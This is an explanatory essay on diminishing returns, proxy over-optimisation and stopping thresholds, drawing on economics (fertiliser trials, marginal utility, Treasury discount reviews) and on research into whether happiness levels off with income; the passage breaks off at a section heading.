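# When Enough Is Enough: Diminishing Returns, Over-Optimisation and the Case for Stopping at a Threshold

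## Metrics, thresholds and three meanings of "diminishing returns"

"Diminishing returns" is an economist's term for a common pattern in which each extra unit of something brings less than the one before. A farmer who spreads more fertiliser gets more grain, but the tenth bag adds less than the first. People have since applied the term beyond farming, to income, exercise, hours of study and the growth of economies. They often use it to support a further claim, that past some level there is enough and it makes sense to stop.

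That further claim does not follow automatically, and several fields have worked on it. Economists compare gains with costs, and psychologists measure how satisfied people are at different incomes. Decision theorists ask when a search should end, and philosophers ask whether a rational person can turn down something better. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took up the question more recently, because a machine can optimise a numerical objective much harder than a person would.

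### Goals, metrics and proxies

Here, a goal is something people want for its own sake, such as health or well-being. Such goals are hard to observe directly, so people usually rely on something they can count. A metric is a measured quantity that guides action towards a goal, and a proxy is a metric that tracks its goal imperfectly. Herbert Simon thought it almost unavoidable that people would substitute something measurable for the goal itself. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978) lists replacing abstract goals with tangible subgoals, whose achievement people can observe and measure, among the standard ways to make an intractable decision tractable.

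Schools are the usual example, with good education as the goal and standardised test scores as the proxy (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023, *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*). Some of the gap between them exists before anyone tries to exploit it. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics*, points out that people have to build proxies with limited time and resources. A test can hold only so many questions. Journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before accepting it, but that information does not exist yet. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, still credits imperfect metrics with improvements in medicine, education and business.

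Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces, is a metric of the same kind on a national scale. In May 2026 an expert group convened by the UN Secretary-General proposed a dashboard of indicators to complement it. The dashboard has 31 indicators, according to United Nations University. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026) still describes GDP as an essential measure of economic output, but says that governments relying on it alone risk an incomplete picture of progress.

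A metric becomes a target when someone sets a required level for it. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on New Zealand's emergency departments, discusses the six-hour limit on a patient's stay. The limit was meant to prevent inappropriately long waits, but a department where every patient waited six hours would meet it perfectly, even though nobody wanted that result.

Six hours is a threshold, meaning the level at which, under some rule, a person or system stops, holds steady or turns to something else. Somebody chooses a threshold, but two other levels exist whether or not anybody has noticed them. The satiation point is the level beyond which more of a quantity adds no value. The turning point is the level beyond which more of it lowers total value, once all costs are counted. If extra units cost anything, the turning point comes before the satiation point, because the gain from one more unit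 falls below its cost before it reaches zero.

### Three claims under one name

Someone who says a pursuit has "hit diminishing returns" may mean that the gains have shrunk, that further gains now require more than they are worth, or that the metric is improving while what it is meant to measure gets worse. These are different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

In the textbook meaning of diminishing returns, the marginal return, or the extra value from one more unit, shrinks as the total grows, though it may stay above zero indefinitely. Exercise follows this pattern. *Physical activity trajectories and accumulation over adulthood* (2025) pooled studies that followed adults over years and measured their activity above the resting rate in MET-hours, a unit of exertion. People who kept up 8.75 MET-hours a week had about a 40% lower risk of death than people who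 stayed inactive. At 17.5 MET-hours the risk was about 46% lower, and going up to 30 added only about 5% more. Walking looks similar. *Daily steps and health outcomes in adults* (Ding et al., 2025) pooled studies of step counts and health, and Ding called the extra benefits beyond 7,000 steps a day "modest" for most of the outcomes examined (University of Sydney, 2025).

The gains are modest, but these figures give no reason to think that the 8,000th step does no good, let alone that it does harm. The figures are associations, so they may partly reflect who chooses to exercise. A flattening curve is still rising, though it is easy to mistake for a flat one. *The increasing cost of happiness*, a study of household income and well-being between 2001 and 2019, found a point at which the emotional gains from income became markedly smaller, but no point at which they fell to zero. Shrinking gains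 are a reason to stop only if the same hour or dollar would do more somewhere else.

The claim that total value starts to fall is stronger. It depends on costs as well as benefits, and it means that the next unit leaves someone worse off even if they have no better use for the effort. Palmero, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental and societal costs of maize production decrease by addressing the uncertainty*, analysed field trials of nitrogen fertiliser on maize in the American Corn Belt. They fitted a curve in which yield rises and then levels off, on average at 198 kg of nitrogen per hectare, which is the satiation point for grain. The farmer's profit peaked earlier, at 180 kg, because the last 18 kg added less than half a per cent of the yield and cost more than that grain was worth. A farmer who maximises profit and counts the costs correctly would therefore stop at 180 kg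 without any special rule about enough.

The remaining claim is that a proxy measure can keep rising while its goal falls, as when pupils' scores go up because teachers have dropped everything that is not on the test. Pushing a proxy past the level at which the goal begins to suffer is over-optimisation. The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, makes the general point that even if a proxy and a target are correlated in the conditions where someone checked, the policy with the highest proxy score may not be the one that best serves the target. It adds that not every proxy becomes harmful when optimised hard. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes the harmful failure from a milder one, in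 which pushing the proxy further just stops helping the goal.

This case is awkward because the reason to stop does not appear in the metric, and better analysis of the recorded figures won't reveal it. Somebody has to assess the goal another way, repair the metric, or set a limit for reasons that are not in the metric.

### A worked example

All three claims can be true of one activity at once. Suppose a firm uses x units of some input and gets a benefit of 100 ln(1 + x), where ln is the natural logarithm. The first unit adds about 69, the tenth about 9.5 and the hundredth about 1. Each further unit adds less, but the benefit never stops rising, so the curve has no satiation point.

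Now let each unit cost 5. The marginal benefit at any level is 100/(1 + x), and the firm does best where this equals the cost:

100/(1 + x) = 5, so x = 19.

At that level the benefit is about 300 and the cost is 95, so the net value is roughly 205. By the firm's accounts, 19 is the right place to stop.

Suppose, though, that the activity also does damage of 0.25x² that nobody records. This is a side effect, a consequence of pursuing a metric that the metric does not record. It is small at first (a quarter of a point for the first unit) and grows quickly. The extra damage per unit is 0.5x, so the condition for the true optimum becomes:

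100/(1 + x) = 5 + 0.5x, which rearranges to x² + 11x − 190 = 0, so x ≈ 9.3.

| Units (x) | Benefit | Recorded net value | Unrecorded damage | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 179 | 154 | 6 | 148 |
| 9.3 | 234 | 187 | 22 | 165 |
| 14 | 271 | 201 | 49 | 152 |
| 19 | 300 | 205 | 90 | 114 |
| 28 | 337 | 197 | 196 | 1 |

(Figures are rounded, so some rows are off by one.)

The benefit column never stops rising, which is the shrinking-gains claim. Recorded net value peaks at a level of 19, but true value peaks at 9.3, which is the real turning point. Between those two levels, recorded net value rises from 187 to 205 while true value falls from 165 to 114, so a firm that stops at 19 gives up nearly a third of the value it could have had. The firm hasn't been careless, because it counted every cost on its books and stopped where recorded net value was highest. Its earlier results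 wouldn't have revealed the problem either. A firm that had only operated at levels up to 9.3 would have found its books an excellent guide, because recorded and true value rise together over that range.

In this example, stopping much too early is also better than stopping at 19, since even x = 5 yields 148. This depends on the numbers chosen, and other curves would give the opposite result.

Fertiliser is again a real example. In *Establishing long-term nitrogen response of global cereals to assess sustainable fertilizer rates*, van Grinsven, Ebanyat and colleagues (2022) combined 25 long-running trials of wheat, maize and barley into a single curve. The first 50 kg of available nitrogen per hectare produce about 39% of the maximum yield, while going from 150 to 200 kg adds about 11%. They then calculated the best application rate for the farm alone and with the cost of pollution included.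 For land that can yield 6 tonnes per hectare, in a country with a GDP of $50,000 per head, these rates were 207 kg and 88 kg per hectare.

In a country with a GDP of $2,000 per head, the two rates were 209 and 197. The curve relating nitrogen to yield was the same in both cases, but the value placed on the damage differed because van Grinsven and colleagues assumed that it rises with income. So a turning point "once all costs are counted" depends partly on how someone prices those costs, and people who agree on every physical measurement can still disagree about the prices.

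*Managing nitrogen in maize production for societal gain* finds society's rate for American counties using the rule from the worked example: add fertiliser until the revenue from one more unit equals its price plus the cost of the pollution it causes. This rule finds the best level of an activity, but the activity is worth doing only if its total gains exceed its total costs. In some counties in the same model, the pollution cost more than the farmers earned even at the best rate, so the best amount of maize to grow there was none.

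### Stopping, holding and redirecting

Maximising means choosing the option with the highest value. Satisficing, a term Simon introduced, means accepting an option that meets one's aspiration level, one's own threshold between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes, without seeking the best one.

Either way, "enough" leaves open what happens next. The activity may simply end. In Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), a house seller regards $15,000 as acceptable and has nothing left to do after taking an offer at that price.

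Many quantities don't stay at the level someone reaches, so it is sensible to hold them steady. A thermostat does this by switching the heating on when the temperature falls below the set level and off when it rises above it. A walker who decides that 7,000 steps a day are enough has to walk them again tomorrow. The fertiliser figures are also rates, so a farmer who settles on 88 kg applies that amount every season. Holding a level can take as much continuing effort as reaching it did, and it requires correction in both directions. A rule that only covers when to stop doesn't help if the level later falls.

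The third response is to turn the effort to something else. Simon had this in mind when he described, in a 1956 paper, an organism that looks for a path that permits "satisfaction at some specified level of all of its needs" (quoted in an essay in Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?*, 2017). Once the organism has eaten enough, it can look for water.

The threshold should be lower when effort could be put to good use elsewhere. In the worked example with the damage included, suppose each unit of input would bring a net value of 5 in some other use. The firm then forgoes 5 for every unit it keeps, and the best level drops from 9.3 to about 6.5. The firm can only work this out if it knows what the other use would bring, and often nobody does. In 1934–5 Simon studied the playgrounds of Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department ran together.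 The two sides agreed on the aims of the programme but argued constantly over how to split the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. The advice in economics textbooks was to balance the marginal return of one against that of the other. Simon concluded that they couldn't, because no measurement connected either kind of spending to results, and because one manager saw a playground as a patch of green in a grey city while the other saw it as a place where children played together under adult guidance.

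## Why further gains are worth less, and when that justifies stopping

In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli published a solution to a puzzle about a game in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is one ducat for heads on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds half a ducat to the average winnings (a half chance of one ducat, a quarter chance of two), and the number of tosses has no limit, so the average is infinite. Yet few people would pay even 20 ducats to play.

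Bernoulli argued that an extra ducat does less for someone who already has a lot. He assumed that the value of a small gain is proportional to the gain and inversely proportional to the person's wealth, so one ducat means as much to someone with 100 as ten ducats mean to someone with 1,000. Adding up small gains on this assumption gives a logarithmic utility function, U(c) = ln c, where utility is a numerical measure of how well off a person is and c is their wealth. Each doubling of wealth then adds the same utility, whether from 100 to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000. By Bernoulli's calculation, the game is worth two ducats to someone who owns nothing, about three to someone with ten, and about six to someone with 1,000.

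### How fast the value falls

The logarithm builds in one particular rate of decline. Economists now usually allow other rates by writing marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, as

U′(c) = c^(−η).

The exponent η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility: when consumption rises by 1%, the value of a further unit falls by about η%. Bernoulli's case is η = 1, and at η = 0 the value doesn't fall at all. This is what an extra dollar is worth to a richer person, compared with what it is worth to a poorer one:

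| η | Twice the income | Ten times | A hundred times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1/10 | 1/100 |
| 1.25 | 0.42 | 1/18 | 1/316 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 1/32 | 1/1,000 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1/100 | 1/10,000 |

The choice of η matters little for modest differences in income but a great deal for large ones, which is where people usually want to say that someone has enough. No entry in the table is zero, and none would be for any other η, because the formula has no satiation point. A researcher who fits the formula to data therefore cannot discover one.

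### What governments assume

Governments need a value for η because public projects benefit people with different incomes, some of them not yet born. The Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, uses η both to weight benefits by income and to discount future benefits. If consumption per head grows by 1.5% a year, people in 30 years will be about 56% richer, and an extra pound will be worth 64% as much as it is now if η is 1, or 57% as much if η is 1.25.

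Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, went through the British evidence for the Treasury. One method infers η from income tax. It assumes that Parliament sets rates so that every taxpayer gives up the same amount of utility, which implies

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate).

If someone pays 20% of their income in tax overall and 30% on the last pound, the implied η is about 1.6. A flat tax would imply exactly 1, since under logarithmic utility losing a fifth of one's income hurts equally at every income level. The British tax schedule gives about 1.5. But Parliament also sets taxes to raise revenue and win elections, so an η estimated this way reflects those aims as well as any view about sacrifice.

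The other methods rely on private behaviour or on surveys. The estimate is about 1.6 when based on how households shift spending between years as interest rates change, and 2.19 when based on how much insurance they buy. Reported life satisfaction at different incomes gives 1.32, with a margin of error that includes 1. The pooled estimate across methods is 1.53. But someone's caution about their own house burning down need not match society's aversion to inequality, so Freeman and Groom give private choices less weight. The median answer in their survey was 1.4 among experts and 1 among all respondents.

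They recommended 1.25, which they describe as a deliberate calibration rather than the result of any single method. The Green Book had been using 1 for comparing years and 1.3 for comparing people, and Freeman and Groom put the plausible range for both at 1 to 1.5. In its 2026 Budget, the government lowered its headline discount rate, the annual rate at which it marks down future benefits, from 3.5% to 3%, and it accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full (University of York, 2026). The discount rate also depends on growth forecasts and an allowance for risk, so η can't be inferred from it alone.

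The US Office of Management and Budget's 2023 guidance used a value of 1.4 for the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. At that value, a benefit to a group on half the median income counts about 2.6 times as much as the same benefit to a group on the median. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* objects that this formula, which appeared only in footnotes, would transform policy if agencies acted on it. *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper* (Capra and Kniesner, 2025) argues that data on happiness don't show this decline in value among the well-off.

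### Why a smaller gain is still a gain

A person who works h hours at an hourly wage w, with no other income, has wh to spend. An extra hour brings in w more, and each unit of that is worth (wh)^(−η), so the hour is worth w(wh)^(−η). If working neither tires them nor takes away leisure they value, they should never stop, whatever η is, because an extra hour is always worth more than zero.

Now let every hour cost them a fixed amount of utility, k. They should stop when the gain from another hour has fallen to k, which happens at

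h = w^((1−η)/η) × k^(−1/η).

The effect of a pay rise on this stopping point depends on η. A higher wage makes each hour of work buy more, but it also makes the person richer, so they need the extra money less. At η = 1 the two effects cancel and hours don't change. Doubling the wage cuts hours by 13% at η = 1.25 and by 21% at η = 1.5, but doubles them at η = 0.5. Real workers have savings, taxes and employers who fix their hours, so these figures don't predict how long anyone will actually work. They do show that a high η isn't a reason to stop unless continuing has some drawback to weigh against the falling gains.

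### Dividing effort between two uses

Often the main drawback of continuing is that the same effort can't go to something else. For example, a clinic might have 28 staff hours a week to divide between vaccinations and blood-pressure checks. It counts how many of each it does and can convert both counts into a common unit of health. If x hours of vaccination produce 60 ln(1 + x) units and y hours of checks produce 30 ln(1 + y), the marginal returns are 60/(1 + x) and 30/(1 + y).

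If another hour of vaccination would add more than the last hour of checks does, the clinic gains by moving an hour across. It can keep improving the split this way until the two marginal returns are equal:

60/(1 + x) = 30/(1 + y), with x + y = 28, so x = 19 and y = 9.

| Vaccination hours | Checking hours | Marginal return, vaccination | Marginal return, checks | Total health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
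| 28 | 0 | 2.1 | 30 | 202 |
| 24 | 4 | 2.4 | 6 | 241 |
| 19 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 249 |
| 14 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 244 |

This is the rule of equal marginal returns, which the economist Hermann Gossen set out in 1854. Neither activity in the example has a satiation point, yet the clinic should stop giving all its time to vaccination after one hour. By then the return on vaccination has dropped from 60 to 30, which equals the starting return on checks. From then on the clinic should spend two-thirds of each hour on vaccination and the rest on checks.

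The right amount of vaccination also depends on how many staff hours the clinic has and what else it could use them for. Nineteen hours is right only when the clinic has 28 hours to split between vaccination and checks. With 58 hours, the best split would be 39 for vaccination and 19 for checks. If the clinic still had 28 hours but a third programme offered 5 units an hour, it should cut vaccination to 11 hours and checks to 5, and move the other 12 hours to the new programme.

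An even split achieves only about 2% less than the best total, so the clinic doesn't need precise curves to do well. It does need the common unit, which the playground managers in Simon's Milwaukee study lacked. If the first hour of checks were worth less than the twenty-eighth hour of vaccination, the returns to an extra hour of each would never be equal, and the clinic should do no checks.

### Where the argument breaks down

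The rule relies on each activity bringing less as it grows, and many don't.

Some value comes in steps. A student with 28 hours left before two exams, each needing 20 hours of revision to pass, gains nothing by splitting the time evenly. One more hour on either subject would still leave a fail, so the marginal returns are equal (both zero) even though this is one of the worst ways to divide the time. The student would do better to spend 20 hours on one exam and give up on the other. If only passing matters, the twentieth hour is also a satiation point, because more revision for that exam adds nothing. Reaching a step can therefore be a very good reason to stop, but stopping after 19 hours because they have achieved nothing so far would be a serious mistake, since one more hour would be enough to pass.

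In a winner-take-all contest, the return to effort depends on what rivals do. In the economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 model, each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. With two contestants and a prize worth 100, each does best to spend 25 if the other does too, and each comes out 25 ahead on average. If both spent 10, their chances would still be even, but each would come out 40 ahead on average. However, the best reply to a rival who spends 10 is to spend about 22, which raises the average gain to about 47. Both would benefit from a limit on effort, but neither has a reason to keep to one alone.

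Compounding also counteracts diminishing value. A sum of 100 that grows at 5% a year adds 5 in the first year and about 33 in the fortieth. Under logarithmic utility, the growing yearly gains exactly offset the falling value of each extra unit of money, so every year of growth is worth as much as the one before. At η = 1.25, the value of a year's growth shrinks by only about 1.2% a year. Skills and scientific knowledge can also build on themselves, though less regularly than a bank balance. Anyone who judges such an activity by its first few years will tend to stop too soon.

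Some goods arguably don't lose value as their number grows. The hundredth person whom a rescue team pulls from a flood has as much to lose as the first. But the same effort usually saves fewer people as the rescue goes on, because the team reaches the easy cases first. If the first million pounds saves ten lives and the second saves two, the second million achieves less, but each life it saves is worth as much as each of the first ten. The only good reason not to spend the second million is that it would do more good elsewhere.

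People's choices about lives are not a reliable guide to how quickly the value of saving further lives declines, because those choices can reverse with the wording. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, respondents chose between two programmes to fight a hypothetical disease that threatened 600 people. When told that one programme would certainly save 200 and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain one, as they would if each further life counted for less. A second group read the same options in terms of deaths (400 for certain, or a two-thirds chance of 600), and 78% chose the gamble.

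### Concave and bounded utility

A utility function is concave if each further unit adds less than the one before, and bounded above if the total can never pass some ceiling. The logarithm, which Bernoulli used to measure the utility of money, is concave but has no ceiling. With enough money, a person could therefore reach any level of utility, although the amounts needed soon become absurdly large.

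For η above 1, the formula puts a ceiling on utility. Let c be income as a multiple of what a person has now, and set utility at zero for c = 1. At η = 2, utility is then 1 − 1/c, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Someone with 100 times their starting income has a utility of 0.99. However much more they earn, they can gain at most another 0.01, about as much as a 1% pay rise gave them at the start. If carrying on would itself reduce their utility by a fixed amount greater than 0.01, they should stop, however good the next opportunity is. Logarithmic utility has no such stopping point, because another hundredfold increase in income would add as much as the first.

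Even so, a bounded function of this kind has no satiation point, so a free gain is still worth taking. Further units add nothing only if the function goes flat, as it does when utility equals income up to some limit and stays constant after that.

The difference between concave and bounded utility matters most for gambles. Suppose a bet halves a person's income unless they win a prize, which can be as large as anyone likes. With logarithmic utility, a large enough finite prize justifies the bet however small the chance of winning. At a 1% chance, income after a win would have to be about 6 × 10²⁹ times what it was. At η = 1.25, no prize justifies the bet unless the chance of winning is above about 16%, and at η = 2 it has to be above 50%. The mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that Bernoulli's solution fails if the prizes in the coin game grow fast enough, because the game's expected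 logarithmic utility is then infinite too. A ceiling on utility prevents this, which is one reason bounded utility also interests people who design artificial agents.

Estimates of η can't settle whether a ceiling exists. There is a ceiling if η is 1.01 but not if it is 1, and surveys and tax schedules can't be used to measure η that precisely. Choosing a bounded function therefore means making a judgement about extreme cases that nobody has observed. That judgement is fairly easy to accept for money but much harder for lives, since a ceiling on the value of lives saved implies that, after enough rescues, saving a million more people would count for less than saving the first one did.

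## Whether happiness levels off as income rises

Researchers have looked harder for a satiation point in income than in almost anything else. If happiness stops rising at some income, people above that level who give up evenings or health to earn more are no happier for the extra money. Since 2010, estimates of that level for the United States have ranged from about $75,000 a year to no limit.

The question is difficult partly because "happiness" covers two measures. Life evaluation, or life satisfaction, is a person's judgement of their life as a whole. Emotional well-being is how good or bad they feel from day to day. Researchers usually plot both against the logarithm of household income, so a straight line means that happiness rises by the same amount each time income doubles, as in Bernoulli's formula.

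### The $75,000 plateau

In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, Kahneman and Deaton (2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup poll of Americans. Respondents rated their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). They also answered yes or no to questions about whether they had felt certain emotions the day before. Kahneman and Deaton combined the answers about happiness, enjoyment and smiling into a score for positive feelings, and those about worry and sadness into a score for "blue" feelings. They scored stress separately.

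Kahneman and Deaton tested for a plateau by comparing neighbouring income groups. Households on $90,000 to $120,000 stood 0.23 of a rung higher on the ladder than those on $60,000 to $90,000, and had more positive feelings and fewer blue ones. Households above $120,000 stood another 0.23 of a rung higher, but none of their emotional scores was significantly better. If the top two groups feel equally good, everyone in the $90,000 to $120,000 group must already be past the satiation point, so Kahneman and Deaton placed that point somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000. Their figure of $75,000 is the midpoint of that range, and they couldn't distinguish it from $65,000 or $85,000 with this survey.

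The evidence for the plateau is therefore the lack of a statistically significant difference between two groups. Positive feelings were about a third of a percentage point higher in the higher-income group, a difference that only just missed the usual standard of significance.

Kahneman and Deaton also warned that people had mistaken the flattening curve in graphs that plot income in dollars for evidence that money stops mattering. Their own plateau would appear on any income scale, because rescaling income doesn't change the average happiness of each income group.

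### Asking people how they feel right now

*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) used 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults. A smartphone app signalled them at random moments, typically three times a day, and asked how they felt right then. They answered on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good".

Average happiness rose linearly with log income. Each unit of log income went with a rise in happiness of 0.109 standard deviations for household incomes up to $80,000 and 0.110 above that. In both ranges, a doubling of income went with a gain of about 0.08 standard deviations.

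Killingsworth thought the yes-or-no questions might explain the earlier plateau through a ceiling effect. Someone who already answers "yes" to having felt happy yesterday can't give a higher answer after becoming happier. In the studies that found the plateau, more than 70% of responses from even the poorest group were at the highest level for positive feelings, as were well over 80% from richer groups. On the smartphone scale, only 5.5% of responses were at the maximum.

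Unlike Gallup's sample, the smartphone sample was not representative of Americans. But its members' incomes closely matched census figures, and their life satisfaction rose with income in the same way as in representative surveys.

### The joint reanalysis

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the disagreement together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) accepted the smartphone measure as the better one, but expected to find the old plateau somewhere in the new data. They guessed that it would appear among an unhappy minority.

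To check, they used quantile regression, which tracks a chosen percentile of happiness instead of the average. The 15th percentile, for example, is the score that 15% of people at a given income fall below. They split the data at $100,000, roughly the top of the 2010 range after adjusting for inflation.

| Position in the happiness ranking | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
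| 5th percentile (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 10th | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 30th | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

At the 15th percentile of happiness, doubling an income below $100,000 goes with about 1.3 more points of happiness on a 100-point scale. Above $100,000, the gain is about 0.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. From the 25th percentile upwards, happiness clearly keeps rising above $100,000. At the 85th percentile, it rises faster with log income above $100,000 than below, the opposite of what a ceiling effect would produce.

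Killingsworth and colleagues concluded that the 2010 questions had measured unhappiness rather than happiness. They compared the questions to a dementia test, which shows how severe someone's dementia is but can't rank healthy people by intelligence, because nearly all of them get full marks. Similarly, the yes-or-no questions identified miserable people but couldn't separate the contented from the delighted. The joint paper suggests that the miseries that remain at incomes above $100,000, such as bereavement or clinical depression, may be ones that money does not relieve.

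All of these effects are small. The correlation between individual happiness and log income was 0.09, so income accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people. Median happiness was only about five points higher, out of 100, at $250,000 than at $15,000. Yet *The Price of Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) reports correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between log income and the average happiness of each income group. Both figures can be right because averaging over a group removes most of the differences between individuals, which income does little to explain.

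Spreading those five points evenly over log income gives a rough estimate: an extra $10,000 a year is associated with about 0.7 of a point for a household on $20,000 and less than 0.1 for one on $200,000. The second figure is still positive, but a person who has to give something up to earn the money could easily lose more than that. In the 2010 survey, the difference in feelings associated with a fourfold difference in income was less than a third of that associated with a headache.

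Each extra dollar adds less happiness as income rises, but high earners don't usually get raises in fixed steps of $10,000. Killingsworth points out that the gaps between incomes grow roughly in proportion to income, so each step up the income distribution may add about as much happiness as the last.

### Where to put the threshold

The joint paper took its $100,000 threshold from the earlier survey rather than estimating it from the smartphone data. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, also assumed two straight lines but tried different dividing points and found that the best fit lay between $175,000 and $250,000. With the split at $200,000, happiness was flat above the threshold at all five happiness percentiles examined, from the 15th to the 85th. So the plateau applied to happy people as well as unhappy ones, but it began at $200,000 rather than $100,000.

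However, this procedure always returns a threshold. Even if happiness rose in a straight line, random variation would make one dividing point fit slightly better than the rest. The best fit therefore shows where a threshold would be if there is one. Bennedsen also cautions that allowing only one break, grouping incomes into bands and leaving out everything except income could introduce error.

Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objected to the two-line model itself. The lines don't have to meet, so the model allows happiness to jump at the threshold. In the joint analysis it does jump upwards at $100,000 for the least happy 15%, which the joint paper doesn't mention. It is hard to see why misery should suddenly lift when a household's income passes a round number. When Arslan required the two lines to meet, the change in slope was no longer significant at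 any of the positions in dispute. (Bennedsen's model allows the same kind of jump.)

Arslan also fitted a flexible curve with no built-in threshold and tested how well it predicted data points left out of the fitting. Its predictions were not clearly better than those of a straight line. If the curve flattened anywhere, it was above $200,000, where the data included few people.

Even a real plateau among the unhappy wouldn't mean that extra money had stopped making them happier. Arslan suggests that the effect of extra income may become less predictable as people get richer, with most spending it well and a few making themselves miserable. Happiness among the least happy could then stay flat while the average gain remained positive. Taxes could also flatten the curve, because these studies used income before tax, and a household whose gross income doubles usually has less than twice as much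 to spend.

### Richer people and other countries

Only 1.2% of the smartphone sample reported incomes above $500,000. To study richer people, Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared 33,269 Americans on a wide range of incomes with two groups of wealthy people from earlier studies, of 49 and 2,129 people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, one group came from the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans and the other consisted of millionaires from around the world.

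BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports that the wealthy groups rated their life satisfaction between 5.5 and 6 out of 7. People earning around $100,000 averaged about 4.6, and those earning $15,000 to $30,000 averaged just above 4. The gap between the wealthy and the middle-income group was almost three times the gap between the middle-income and low-income groups.

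This is good evidence against a low satiation point for life satisfaction, but Kahneman and Deaton had not found one. Their plateau was in daily emotions, which nobody measured in the wealthy groups. Killingsworth thinks daily emotions probably follow the same pattern as life satisfaction, since the two are closely related in the smartphone data.

Higher income alone may not explain the size of the gap. Life satisfaction rose by about half a point between the low-income group and people on $100,000. If it kept rising at the same rate per doubling of income, it would reach 5.5 only at an income above $1 million a year, and many people with a net worth of a few million earn far less than that. Wealth may give people something that a high income doesn't, such as security. The wealthy groups may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as age or who agreed to answer.

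Evidence from Europe points towards a plateau. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) used surveys of more than a million people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, without choosing the shape of the curve in advance. Their algorithms build large numbers of decision trees. Each tree sorts people into smaller and smaller groups by income, age, health and other characteristics, and predicts life satisfaction for each group. The researchers tested the predictions on the fifth of respondents left out of the training data.

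Life satisfaction rose with log income over most of the range. It stopped rising at about €50,000 in Germany and £40,000 in the UK, with incomes adjusted for household size. The American data showed no plateau, but they grouped all incomes of $100,000 or more together, so they could not have shown one above that level.

The European result is surprising because it shows a plateau in life satisfaction, where the American studies keep finding none. Two features of the method might contribute to the plateau. A tree makes the same prediction for everyone in a group, and it tends to group high earners together where they are scarce, which produces a flat line. The curves also hold other characteristics constant, including health and home ownership. If money makes people more satisfied partly by helping them buy a home, comparing people with the same housing leaves out that benefit.

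A much broader survey in 2025 found no clear plateau. Respondents rated ten statements about matters such as their energy and their support from people close to them. *In a 92-country survey of nearly 54,000 people, well-being kept rising* (Lagidze, 2026), by one of the survey's 261 authors, reports that well-being went on rising with income, though by a little less at each step. This worldwide pattern could still hide plateaus at different incomes in different countries.

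### How people use the scale

All of these studies rely on people turning a feeling into an answer, and how they do it could change the shape of the curve. Income w affects happiness, h(w), and the respondent converts happiness into a response, r(h). Researchers see only the combination, r(h(w)). Suppose every extra dollar added the same amount of happiness, but people needed a bigger improvement to move from 8 to 9 than from 4 to 5. Their answers would rise more slowly at higher incomes, just as they would if extra dollars added less happiness.

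Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, tried to separate the two explanations using response times. A very happy person says so quickly, while someone near the borderline hesitates, so response times indicate how strong the feeling behind an answer is. The data came from 3,743 people who had said online whether they were "rather happy" or "rather unhappy". Benkert and colleagues divided them into those with household incomes below $40,000, between $40,000 and $70,000, and above $70,000.

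If extra income brings less and less happiness, the middle group should be happier on average than a mixture of the poorer and richer groups with the same average income. The answers and response times were consistent with a condition that guarantees this (p-values were above 0.9), and they clearly contradicted the reverse condition. That supports diminishing returns, although failing to reject the first condition doesn't confirm it. The test can't show whether happiness plateaus, because everyone above $70,000 was in one group.

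Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, ran experiments on how people use response scales and found that the steps between answers were only mildly unequal. They also recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers to see how unequal steps could change them. Most estimates kept their sign under plausible spacings, although about a quarter of the well-being results could be reversed. The estimates' relative sizes were much less stable. For instance, the income needed to make up for being unemployed varied substantially.

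The rate at which extra income loses value, η, is also a relative size, because it compares the gain from extra income at a high income with the gain at a low one. The life satisfaction estimate of η that the British Treasury's reviewers considered, 1.32, therefore depends partly on how people use the scale.

Whether happiness levels off at all is a somewhat safer question, at least for the median person. Kaiser and Lepinteur note that stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change the ranking of medians. If happier people always give higher answers, a rise in median happiness will raise the median answer, however unevenly people space the numbers. Yes-or-no questions don't meet that condition, because people with very different levels of happiness can all answer "yes".

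### Whether the money is the cause

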